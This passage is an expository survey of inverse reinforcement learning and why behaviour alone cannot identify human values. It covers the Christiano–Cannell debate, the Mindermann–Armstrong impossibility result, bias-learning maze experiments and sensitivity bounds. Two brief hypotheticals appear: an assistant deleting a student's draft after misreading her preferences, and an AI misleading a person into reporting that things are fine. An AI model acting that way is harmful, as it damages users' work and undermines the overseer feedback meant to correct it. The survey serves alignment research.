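Cannell then wrote the model out to see what the objection meant. With a small slip in the notation corrected, it consists of a world model p(s,a,s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and three equations:

π(s) = argmax_a Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ p(s,a,s′)[R(s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

Here π is the policy, V(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s onwards, and R is the utility function. A state is the person's entire history of observations. The learner adjusts p, R and γ until the policy matches what the person did.

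He saw that nothing forces the learner to keep p and R separate. He wrote that the learner could set the reward to 1 everywhere and put everything else into the world model. This example fails as stated, because if every state has a reward of 1, every action is worth 1/(1−γ) whatever the world model is, and the model can't explain why the person chose one action over another. It works if the learner instead gives a reward of 1 to a single imaginary state and adopts a false world model in which whatever the person is about to do leads there. This model predicts the person's actions perfectly but contains nothing about what the person values.

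In Christiano's own example, which needs no false beliefs about the world, the reward is 1 if the last action in the history is the one a good model of the person would have predicted, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward does what the person does, mistakes included. If the person is imperfect, this reward can fit the data as closely as anyone likes, whereas a model of the person as a perfect planner mispredicts every mistake. But if the designers give this reward to a stronger planner, they get at best an imitation of the person that takes a lot of computing power. The learner could reject this reward only on the basis of its prior assumptions.

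Cannell conceded that the model needed more structure than four lines. His initial guess was about 100 lines, which he called perhaps "slightly optimistic". In a second version, the learner first trains its world model separately, on data that includes situations in which nobody acts. It also keeps the world model no more complex than the human cortex, which Cannell took to be the part of the brain that models the world. It then fits the whole model, including the reward, to people's actions.

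This deals with the imaginary state, because a world model trained on real observations would not include it. Cannell said that it dealt with Christiano's reward too, but he didn't show how. That reward works with a true world model, so the learner would also need a limit on how complicated the reward function may be. Someone would have to choose a limit tight enough to exclude a prediction of the person but loose enough to allow everything the person cares about.

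Training the world model separately can also go wrong when the person has false beliefs. Suppose someone drinks from a well without knowing it's contaminated. A learner that has seen the test results, and assumes the person knows them too, will conclude that the person doesn't mind falling ill. Limiting the world model to the size of a human cortex reduces what it can learn, but doesn't give it the same gaps in knowledge as that person.

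### The Atari test and the most likely action

Cannell wanted to settle the matter by experiment. He cared much more about whether the agent did what people wanted than about what was in its slots. DeepMind had trained an agent to play Atari games using the score as its reward. Cannell proposed hiding the score and having an agent infer a reward from records of expert human play. For comparison, a second agent would learn only to copy the experts. He predicted that the copying agent would pick up human errors and level off at human skill, while the IRL agent would eventually infer something close to the score and play almost as well as DeepMind's original. In a variation, the experts would try to score highly without killing any other characters, as a first small demonstration of learning ethical behaviour from people.

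Christiano agreed with Cannell that the IRL agent would probably beat the copy, so the experiment couldn't settle their disagreement. But he doubted that the method would reach perfect play. He thought that with unlimited data and enough distinct states, most and perhaps all existing IRL models end up doing whatever the expert is most likely to do in each state. He asked Cannell for a counterexample and didn't get one.

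The Boltzmann model shows why this happens. Suppose that in one position the expert makes a bad move 70% of the time and the right move 30%. With β = 1, the learner concludes that the bad move is better by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 units. An agent that maximises the learned reward will make the bad move every time and do worse than the expert. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theorem by Skalse and Abate with the same implication. As the data grow without limit, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies only for people who take the best action more often than any other.

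Cannell replied that doing the most likely thing sounded identical to copying, and Christiano accepted this, but the distinction is useful. An expert who finds the best move 90% of the time gets through 20 moves without an error on only about 12% of attempts. An agent that always makes the expert's most common move never errs in those positions. So even a crude error model can make an AI perform much better than its teacher, as long as the teacher's mistakes are scattered. The same model makes things worse when most people make the same mistake most of the time, as they do with many of the biases that psychologists study.

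In Atari, a learner can also do better than copying the expert's most likely action, because the score is a simple function of what is on the screen. If the learner strongly prefers simple rewards, it can settle on the score as the expert's goal and treat moves that don't serve it as mistakes, even common ones, but it must then accept a worse fit to the data. Christiano called this "very delicate" and pointed out that Cannell had wanted the data to outweigh the prior. The preference for simple rewards helps in Atari because people designed the games around a simple score, and nobody has shown that human values are simple in the same way.

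### Where the debate ended

In his last reply to Christiano, Cannell summed up the argument and proposed measuring success as improvement over copying. He put off the question of how anyone would know that the recovered utility function was the true one. He now thought the full approach "seems to require reverse engineering the brain". Christiano did not answer, and the thread moved on to whether researchers should start from unlimited computing power or from small working systems.

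Christiano had the stronger argument about the unlimited case. Cannell began by saying that the data would determine almost everything, and ended by asking for increasingly detailed models of the brain. Later in the same comments, he wrote that another researcher's scheme for learning values would probably suffer from the problem Christiano had raised, because nothing in it forced the reward to be separate from the rest of the agent. He suggested fixing this with more complex priors or training tricks, which the designers would have to supply because the learner had not found them in its data.

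They still disagreed about where the structure would come from. Cannell was cautiously optimistic that neuroscience and machine learning would provide it as both fields advanced. More capable AI could well speed up research on the brain, so part of the weak-learner argument survives. But suppose researchers had a complete wiring diagram of the dieter's brain. They might find one circuit that is active when she refuses the cake and another when she eats it. They would still have to decide which expresses what she wants and which gets in the way.

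Christiano said that even a 75% chance of success wouldn't change his outlook much, and that mainstream AI research was contributing little to solving the problem. He did think an AI could learn how a person would answer if asked whether things seem to be going well, and he had mostly worked on methods that use this ability. These methods don't need to find a utility function inside the person. But the answer is only as good as the person's understanding of the situation, and someone whom the AI has misled may say that everything is fine.

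### How a problem can be solved in principle and still be open

The commenter on Armstrong's rocket said that existing IRL algorithms solve that problem in principle, while Christiano says that goal inference is an open problem even with unlimited resources. These claims are compatible because they are about different demonstrators. Armstrong's first rocket post in *Goal completion* explicitly sets aside bias and error by the human expert, and an appendix proves that the expert's flights are the best possible. The learner's assumption that every move serves the pilot's goals is therefore correct. A known algorithm can find rewards that make the flights optimal, though some ambiguities remain even with a perfect demonstrator.

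Now suppose that the flights stay the same but the pilot may not be perfect. Taking 12 turns instead of nine no longer has to mean that accelerations of 2 are unpleasant. The pilot may not have known the engine could produce them, or may have been unable to work out the nine-turn plan.

Christiano's table would help a great deal here, because the learner could look up what the pilot would do after reading the engine manual or being given the nine-turn plan. If the pilot then switches to the faster flight, ignorance probably explains the earlier gentle flying. That inference still assumes that people's choices show what they want more reliably when they are better informed. If the pilot keeps flying gently, the learner has to decide whether the reason is a taste for comfort, a habit or a groundless fear, and it needs a rule for which of these to respect.

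People who start badly and improve fall between the perfect pilot and the pilot with unknown errors. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) treat IRL's assumption of a nearly optimal human as a big limitation and study demonstrators who are still learning. In one version, the demonstrator's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the demonstrator gradually approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. The researchers prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and prove that no guarantee is possible for others. In both versions, the demonstrator's mistakes become less serious or less common with practice, so later behaviour is a better guide than earlier behaviour. But a city planner who gets only one attempt has no later behaviour to learn from, and someone with a lifelong bias may never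 overcome it.

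## The proof that behaviour and simplicity do not determine preferences

Christiano and Cannell did not settle whether favouring simple explanations could separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Scientists already favour simplicity when they choose a simple curve from the infinitely many that pass through a set of data points. Armstrong at first thought that this might work for preferences too. In a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he explained why it doesn't, and in 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong developed the argument into a paper. They conclude that IRL methods can't find a reasonable reward function for a person "no matter how powerful they become" unless someone builds in assumptions that no observation could supply.

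The paper shows that even unlimited data and computing power don't by themselves provide the right way to connect evidence to goals. It comes from the researcher who had offered goal completion as a help for "lesser agents". His earlier concession about extreme computing power depended on someone finding that connection.

### A driver with two routes

Suppose a driver takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on the other 20%. The learner already knows that the driver is Boltzmann-rational, but doesn't know β, the number that sets how strongly the driver's choices follow value. Under this model,

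β(Q_A − Q_B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The trips fix only the product of β and the difference in value.

| β | Q_A − Q_B | What the driver is like | Predicted share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers A | 80% |
| 2 | 0.69 | Prefers A by half as much, but chooses more carefully | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers B and usually takes the worse route | 80% |

The learner can estimate the product to within about 0.5 after 100 trips and about 0.05 after 10,000. It still has no information about β, because all three drivers would have produced the same trips.

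If the driver is equally careful in every decision, the choice between β = 1 and β = 2 only changes the units. The choice matters when the driver is more careful about some things than others. Suppose the same driver also picks one supermarket over another 80% of the time. If β is 1 for roads and 2 for supermarkets, getting the better road matters twice as much to the driver as getting the better supermarket. If β is the same for both, they matter equally. An assistant that has to give up one for the other has to determine which of these is true.

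The sign of β always matters. With β = 1 the assistant drives the person along route A every time, and with β = −1 it takes route B every time. A negative β seems absurd, and standard IRL algorithms exclude it from the start, based on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them. That assumption is sensible, but the learner didn't infer it from the trips.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

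Mindermann and Armstrong drop the Boltzmann assumption and allow any connection, which they call a *planner*, between reward and behaviour. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns the policy that a person with that reward would follow. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are a *compatible pair* when p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. The learner is given π in full, as with Christiano's lookup table, and is also told how the environment works. The paper's policies are deterministic, but a footnote extends the setting to pseudo-random ones, so it covers drivers who vary their route.

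The first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. For example, a cook who chops onions every evening may want to make dinner, or may want to burn down the kitchen but plan so badly that they chop onions instead. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a No Free Lunch result, after a family of theorems which show that no method can learn without assumptions. They also connect it to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

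Watching the cook in more kitchens removes much of the classic ambiguity about rewards, but it doesn't help here, because the cook could want to commit arson and have a planner that fails at it in every kitchen.

An AI that infers the wrong reward function could have high *regret*, which is the difference between the most reward any policy could get and the reward its own policy gets. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that, whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the reward R and the policy π′ produce the largest regret, D, then under R the AI's policy either falls short of the best by at least D/2 or beats π′ by at least D/2. In the second case, π′ beats the AI's policy by at least D/2 under −R, so the AI's regret under −R is at least D/2. Since behaviour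 alone rules out neither R nor −R, even a cautious policy can't guarantee regret below D/2.

### Three explanations that are too simple

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out cases that look as contrived as the incompetent arsonist. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept but that are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

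- **A greedy maximiser of "do what I do".** The reward is 1 for whatever action the person takes in each situation and 0 for any other action. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **A minimiser of the negative.** The reward is −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for any other action. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **An agent indifferent to reward.** The reward is always 0. The planner ignores it and returns the person's policy.

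The first pair uses essentially the same reward that Christiano had described to Cannell. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong said that such an explanation implies every decision in our lives has been the best one we could have made.

To see why these pairs are cheap, start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns it into a program for the policy π, at a cost of c₁ extra bits. A program for π needs only a short wrapper to become one of the three pairs. For the greedy maximiser, the wrapper checks whether an action matches π, returns 1 or 0, and loops over the actions to find the highest value. The minimiser needs two minus signs as well. For the indifferent agent, the wrapper returns π and a zero. If the longest wrapper takes c₂ bits, then

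K(any of the three pairs) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c₁ + c₂,

where K is the length of the shortest program. The two constants don't depend on how complicated the person is. If the simplest pair takes a billion bits and the additions take a few hundred, the unacceptable pairs are longer by less than one part in a million.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair needs a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that the few basic operations in their wrappers be short to write. This condition is mild, but they admit that which languages count as reasonable is an open problem, and they call these results semi-formal.

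A second construction reverses the person's real preferences. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the description is longer by only two minus signs. For example, if a woman saves for retirement and occasionally overspends, a description of almost the same length explains her behaviour by saying that she wants to be poor but usually chooses actions that work against that goal.

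Engineers can describe the same controller as maximising a reward or minimising its negative without misleading anyone. Having two such descriptions becomes harmful when someone takes the reward from one of them and gives it to a machine to maximise, which is what IRL is for.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help. A limit on the reward would have excluded Christiano's example, but it allows the indifferent agent, whose reward is the simplest possible. A limit on the planner still allows the greedy maximiser. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a learner could then copy the person's behaviour through the planner in half of all situations and through the reward in the other half. Penalising computing time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent agent, since it takes about as long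 to run as the policy.

### Is the true explanation longer?

So far the proof shows that bad explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one, but not that a learner would choose them. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit. If the true pair were the shortest explanation and the indifferent agent were 300 bits longer, the learner would favour the true pair by odds of 2³⁰⁰ to one, even if both explanations were about a billion bits long.

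Mindermann and Armstrong therefore also need the true pair to be substantially longer than the three bad ones. By "true" they mean a pair that fits human judgements about what is rational. They conjecture that this is so and give three arguments for it.

They first point out that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about people's mistakes. Psychologists have found that people will pay more or less for goods depending on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable pair has to include how strong this effect is for each good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the indifferent agent can leave all of this out, because an agent with no preferences makes no mistakes.

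Their second argument is that people disagree about which choices are rational, so a particular account reflects the person who wrote it as well as the person it describes. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People even assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes and have not found one.

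A critic replied that the argument does not compare the true pair with the simplest one. People are complicated, so the true pair may be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. The critic also thought that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and they too could use a degenerate explanation in which the initial conditions list everything that ever happens and the laws do nothing.

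Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unzips into a picture, and another unzips into the same picture plus an extra, detailed one. If both files are as small as possible, the file with two pictures must be larger, unless there is a short way to compute the extra picture from the first. The first picture stands for the person's behaviour, and the extra picture stands for a record of how mistaken the person is in each situation. Nobody has found a short way to compute that record from the behaviour.

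That makes the conjecture plausible, but the critic is right that nobody has proved it. The comparison with physics would be more worrying if people had a separate reward in the way that the universe seems to have simple laws, but Christiano had already given reasons to doubt that they do. The critic also suspected that simplicity is not enough, partly because a better theory of the brain might not divide people into a planner and a reward.

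This objection does not undermine the result about reversed preferences. Even if the true pair were the shortest explanation, its reversed version would be only a few bits longer. Which of the two is shorter could depend on whether the programming language makes "maximise" or "minimise" easier to write.

### What people add to the data

The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not with further assumptions, and Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the problem is hopeless. The theorem also applies to people, so the shared assumptions that let them judge each other's preferences must go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Mindermann and Armstrong call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

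Economists face a similar choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the product of a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, and explains that behaviour alone can't separate them. A researcher who fixes one part can use the data to learn about another. For a player who is serving, for example, the researcher can set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, restrict the form of the player's beliefs, and then infer those beliefs. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and infer rewards instead, which is the approach that goes wrong in the case of the contaminated well.

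Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator let a learner infer more about reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a learner knows only that the demonstrator's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can infer which action the demonstrator prefers in each state, but not whether the second-best action is nearly as good or a disaster. If the demonstrator becomes Boltzmann-rational, the less common choices also carry information, and the error in the inferred reward has a limit that depends on how often the demonstrator visits each state. But the researchers point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

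The assumption can also be about a specific human limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that paying attention takes effort and that people allocate their attention rationally. From choices in several environments, its method infers which combinations of rewards and attention costs could explain those choices. Someone who picks a poor insurance policy may then have done so to avoid the effort of comparing policies, rather than because they wanted poor insurance.

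A known bias can make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person next to a hole, with a reward on each side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one the person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. The theorem's problem doesn't arise here, because the learner already knows what kind of mistakes the person makes.

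### Learning the biases and the rewards together

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested whether deep learning could find a demonstrator's biases. They begin with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If a learning algorithm assumes that mistakes are random, it can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. If it assumes that the student cares too much about the near future, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

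The researchers knew about the theorem, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough, because someone who perfectly maximises R and someone who perfectly minimises −R behave identically in every environment. They tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the learner is given the demonstrator's reward in some tasks and uses those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans. In the other, the learner is given no rewards, but the researchers assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner starts with a planner trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

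The tests used randomly generated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Of the 12 simulated demonstrators, six chose the action they calculated to be best. One of these was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other two valued the near future too highly, one without foreseeing temptation and one while planning around it. The remaining six demonstrators were noisy versions of the first six. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Methods that were given some of the rewards used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

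The planner was a neural network that imitates the steps of planning. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to assume an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and also tried an exact planner that assumes near-perfect behaviour. The score is the true reward an optimal planner earns when it follows the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Method | All 12 | Six without noise | Six with noise |
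|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Learns planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Learns both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming a fixed model. Two versions learned the planner and rewards together, and comparing them bears most directly on the theorem. With the same network and demonstrations, starting from a near-optimal planner raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

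When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, the version without this start predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%, because several moves are often equally good, but its inferred reward was the best of the three, earning 98% of the maximum. Anyone choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned the worst reward.

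The same experiment also shows a failure caused by a weak learner. For the optimal demonstrator, the network that started near optimal earned 88.5%, about ten points less than the exact planner, because it planned only approximately. Better networks should close that gap. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, but for noisy demonstrators the exact planner, with its wrong assumption, scored far below the networks that learned.

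The assumptions were also roughly true of these demonstrators, because the researchers had built them that way. All 12 pursued their rewards fairly competently, and each kept the same bias in every maze. A real person's biases may vary between tasks, so that they plan holidays well but pensions badly. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a constant bias across tasks is a strong assumption, and they did not test on human data.

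### Looking inside the head

If behaviour isn't enough, the learner could examine what produces it. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests that he has the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

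Alice's thoughts would show the difference. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. But a researcher who finds this calculation in her brain has to know which quantity represents her chance of winning, and her neurons aren't labelled. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer assumes that she is then trying to get what she wants.

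Even a fully labelled algorithm sometimes does not determine what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent with two buttons, B(0) and B(1). It presses B(0) until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then it presses B(1). Another press of X switches it back. The agent contains nothing beyond this algorithm, which fits at least three accounts of what it wants. It may want B(0) pressed, in which case pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. It may want B(1) pressed, in which case pressing X frees it from a constraint. Or pressing X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

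Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless someone also had a function that turns a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Brain data would rule out many explanations. For example, if Alice's brain never represents the odds, she is probably not playing by them. But someone would still have to choose the function for interpreting the brain, as with the two circuits in the dieter's brain, and that choice is a normative assumption.

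### Favouring the most capable interpretation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disputes the idea that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. Kosoy proposes a measure of how intelligently a person's behaviour serves a possible goal. For a goal U and a set of beliefs about the world, the measure is

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well by U) − C(U) − D,

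where C is complexity, including the cost of computation, and D is larger the further the beliefs are from a neutral starting point. The best interpretation of a person is the one that gives the highest g.

For example, suppose the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 10,000 bits to describe, and any policy that plays as well as a certain grandmaster takes at least ten million. If the goal is to win and the grandmaster's beliefs are neutral, g is about ten million. If the goal is "do what I do", describing it takes about as many bits as describing the grandmaster, so g falls to about zero. g is no higher for the indifferent agent, because the simplest possible policy satisfies a goal that is always zero. g is also low if the goal is to lose, because a player who resigns on the first move would serve that goal better than the grandmaster.

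This measure excludes all three degenerate pairs and the reversed preferences, which is more than ordinary simplicity can do. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. That assumption will sometimes be wrong. If a man wins every argument with his wife and regrets it afterwards, the measure would favour the conclusion that he wants to win, because he is better at winning arguments than at having a happy marriage.

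A high g also doesn't settle the goal completely. In the discussion of Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, a counterexample refuted the original version of a conjecture about utility functions. Setting the utility to zero after an action that the agent never takes leaves the agent's behaviour optimal. Kosoy has said that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the person's goal, not necessarily to recover the goal itself. That is easier, but it still depends on the original assumption when the person and the AI would act differently.

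### How much has to be added

In the comments on a later repost of his blog post, Armstrong said that he wanted to get around his impossibility result rather than abandon IRL. He described his whole research agenda as a way of defining the necessary assumptions, and he expected this work to be long and complicated.

One commenter thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. This counts against a reward for being stabbed, and a modest collection of similar examples should rule out most dangerous rewards. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward takes at most one bit of information, but a huge number of wrong rewards would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. By the time the examples had excluded them all, he said, the designers would have written the right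 reward by hand.

When asked for details, the commenter proposed a scoring rule for a learner that receives examples of what people did and didn't do. The rule would favour planner-reward pairs that predict these examples and give higher reward to the things people did, and it would penalise complexity in both the planner and the reward. The requirement that people's actions earn high reward is the main safeguard against reversed preferences. Like Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start, it assumes that people mostly do what is good for them. Another commenter asked what would happen if people were unknowingly making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would. A learner that assumes people are good at getting what they want might conclude that they want the terrible future.

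Armstrong and the commenter agreed that the learner needs normative assumptions, but disagreed on how many. In the mazes, one rough assumption was enough to recover most of the reward. For human values as a whole, a single instruction to trust what people say about their own mistakes would not be enough, even with data to fill in the rest. People's accounts of their mistakes change with culture and with the order of the questions, so the designers would also have to choose whose account to trust, and when.

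## Whether a more accurate model of people yields more accurate values

Even if researchers agree on the normative assumptions that Armstrong asked for, their model of people will be slightly wrong. The two sides of the dispute disagree about how much this error affects the inferred reward. If the error in the reward shrinks steadily as the model improves, progress in AI and psychology will gradually fix IRL. But if a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, a far more capable learner could predict people almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they value.

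### A walk to a closed café

In a post on the Alignment Forum, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can be wrong about a person's abilities, knowledge, or long-term plans. For example, a learner whose model leaves out the stairs outside a restaurant may infer that a wheelchair user who never eats there dislikes the food.

Their example of a mistake about what a person knows is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this has to explain the trip some other way, such as by a fondness for walking. Suppose the customer values a drink at 4 and the walk at −1, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the café is open. Going is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 more than staying at home, and a Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1 goes about 93% of the time. The learner assumes the customer chose only a walk, so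 it infers that the walk is worth +2.6. Records of a thousand such customers would make it more confident in this wrong value.

The error becomes manageable once the learner allows for false beliefs. If it knows the disutility of the walk and has to guess the probability p that the customer had in mind, it infers a value of 3.6/p for the drink. A guess of 0.3 gives 12, a guess of 0.6 gives 6, a guess of 0.8 gives 4.5, and the correct 0.9 gives 4. The inferred value gets more accurate as the guess improves, and the weak-learner argument depends on this pattern.

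A more accurate model can also make the inferred value less accurate, because two errors may cancel. A learner that wrongly models the customer as certain the café is open, and wrongly sets the disutility of the walk at 1.4, correctly infers that the drink is worth 4. If researchers correct only the customer's modeled belief, to 90%, the inferred value rises to 4.4.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran an experiment on procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer R, the value she places on finishing. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. One learner modeled her as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that she did not care about the task. When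 she finished on the ninth day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. Another learner allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give the present too much weight, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Long plans create a further problem, because a badly wrong reward can predict behaviour almost as well as the right one. Suppose a student does boring exercises for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which the student enjoys boring exercises predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the exam but mispredicts two of the study days is correct on only 98, so a learner that picks the more accurate model ends up with the wrong values.

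One could object that the right model would also predict finer details, such as which exercises the student picks, and so would eventually predict behaviour best. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. In language modelling, programs that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted the next word better than programs built around grammatical trees, although linguists expected the opposite.

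### A guarantee and its condition

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied when a small error in the human model is safe. They describe the reward with a list of numbers, θ, one of which might be the value of a drink. The true list is θ*, and the learner's estimate, θ̂, is the list that makes the recorded actions most likely under its human model. They measure the error in θ̂ directly because in some environments a tiny error in the reward can cause a large loss.

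Their first theorem is pessimistic. Take any environment with continuous actions, any human model, any set of recorded actions and any ε > 0. There is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The distance is at least half the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. (The paper's constant is a half for the squared distance, but the argument supports only a quarter, which amounts to half the distance.)

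A slightly adjusted version of the paper's example shows how this can happen. An action a is a number between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ), so a person with θ near 0 prefers actions near 0 and a person with θ near 1 prefers actions near 1. The person in this example has θ near 0 but overweights, by a factor of a billion, the actions in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.999. They choose from this interval only about six times in 10,000, so a model that omits the overweighting describes them very well. But if the only recorded action is 0.999, a learner using that model wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

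The trick works because the quirk affects exactly the situations that the data happen to cover. Ten thousand further choices by the same person would reveal the quirk. Hong and colleagues think cases like this are unlikely in practice, and their second theorem gives a condition that rules them out.

The condition is *strong log-concavity*. Write m(a|s,θ) for the probability that the model gives to action a in state s when the reward numbers are θ. As θ varies, the logarithm of this probability must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. With unlimited data, the proof takes two steps. Let D(θ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for θ, averaged over the states the person visits. It is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The learner picks the θ̂ that minimises its average loss L(θ) = −E[ln m(a|s,θ)],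 so the curvature gives

L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≥ (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

The same difference in loss equals D(θ*) − D(θ̂), which is at most D(θ*). Therefore

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D(θ*).

If the model's predictions of behavior under the true reward become exact, the error in the inferred reward disappears. Hong and colleagues require the condition to hold for both the person and the model, but this version of the argument requires it only for the model, where designers can check it.

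The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on c. Suppose a driver values route A above route B by 1.39, for which the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 80% of trips on A. Out of habit, the driver takes A on 90% of trips, so the learner infers a difference of 2.20, an error of 0.81. If designers know in advance that the difference lies between −3 and 3, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1.27. The bound rises to 3.3 if they allow −5 to 5, and to 40 if they allow −10 to 10, which is wider than the whole range. The guarantee is weakest when the model has to allow for people who almost always make the same choice.

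### How well real people fit the condition

Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The condition seems natural for a single choice between two flavours, but it can fail when people plan ahead. In their example of a three-by-three grid, the value of going up from the centre is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

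Many ordinary actions are like this. Someone who moves to a big city may love its theatres and dislike its nightclubs, or the reverse. The move fits both sets of values about equally well, so a tiny error in the model can determine which one the learner infers. A planner values an action by the best plan that begins with it, and the best plan can change as the reward changes. The condition is therefore plausible for choices between brands of tea, but much less plausible for choices about education, money or where to live, which keep many different plans open.

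The experiments tested whether the relationship between model error and reward error holds anyway. The first set used grids of 8 by 4 squares with a goal worth 3, a closer stopping place worth 1, and lava worth nothing. The agent had a 30% chance of slipping in a different direction from the one it chose. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and went for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping place.

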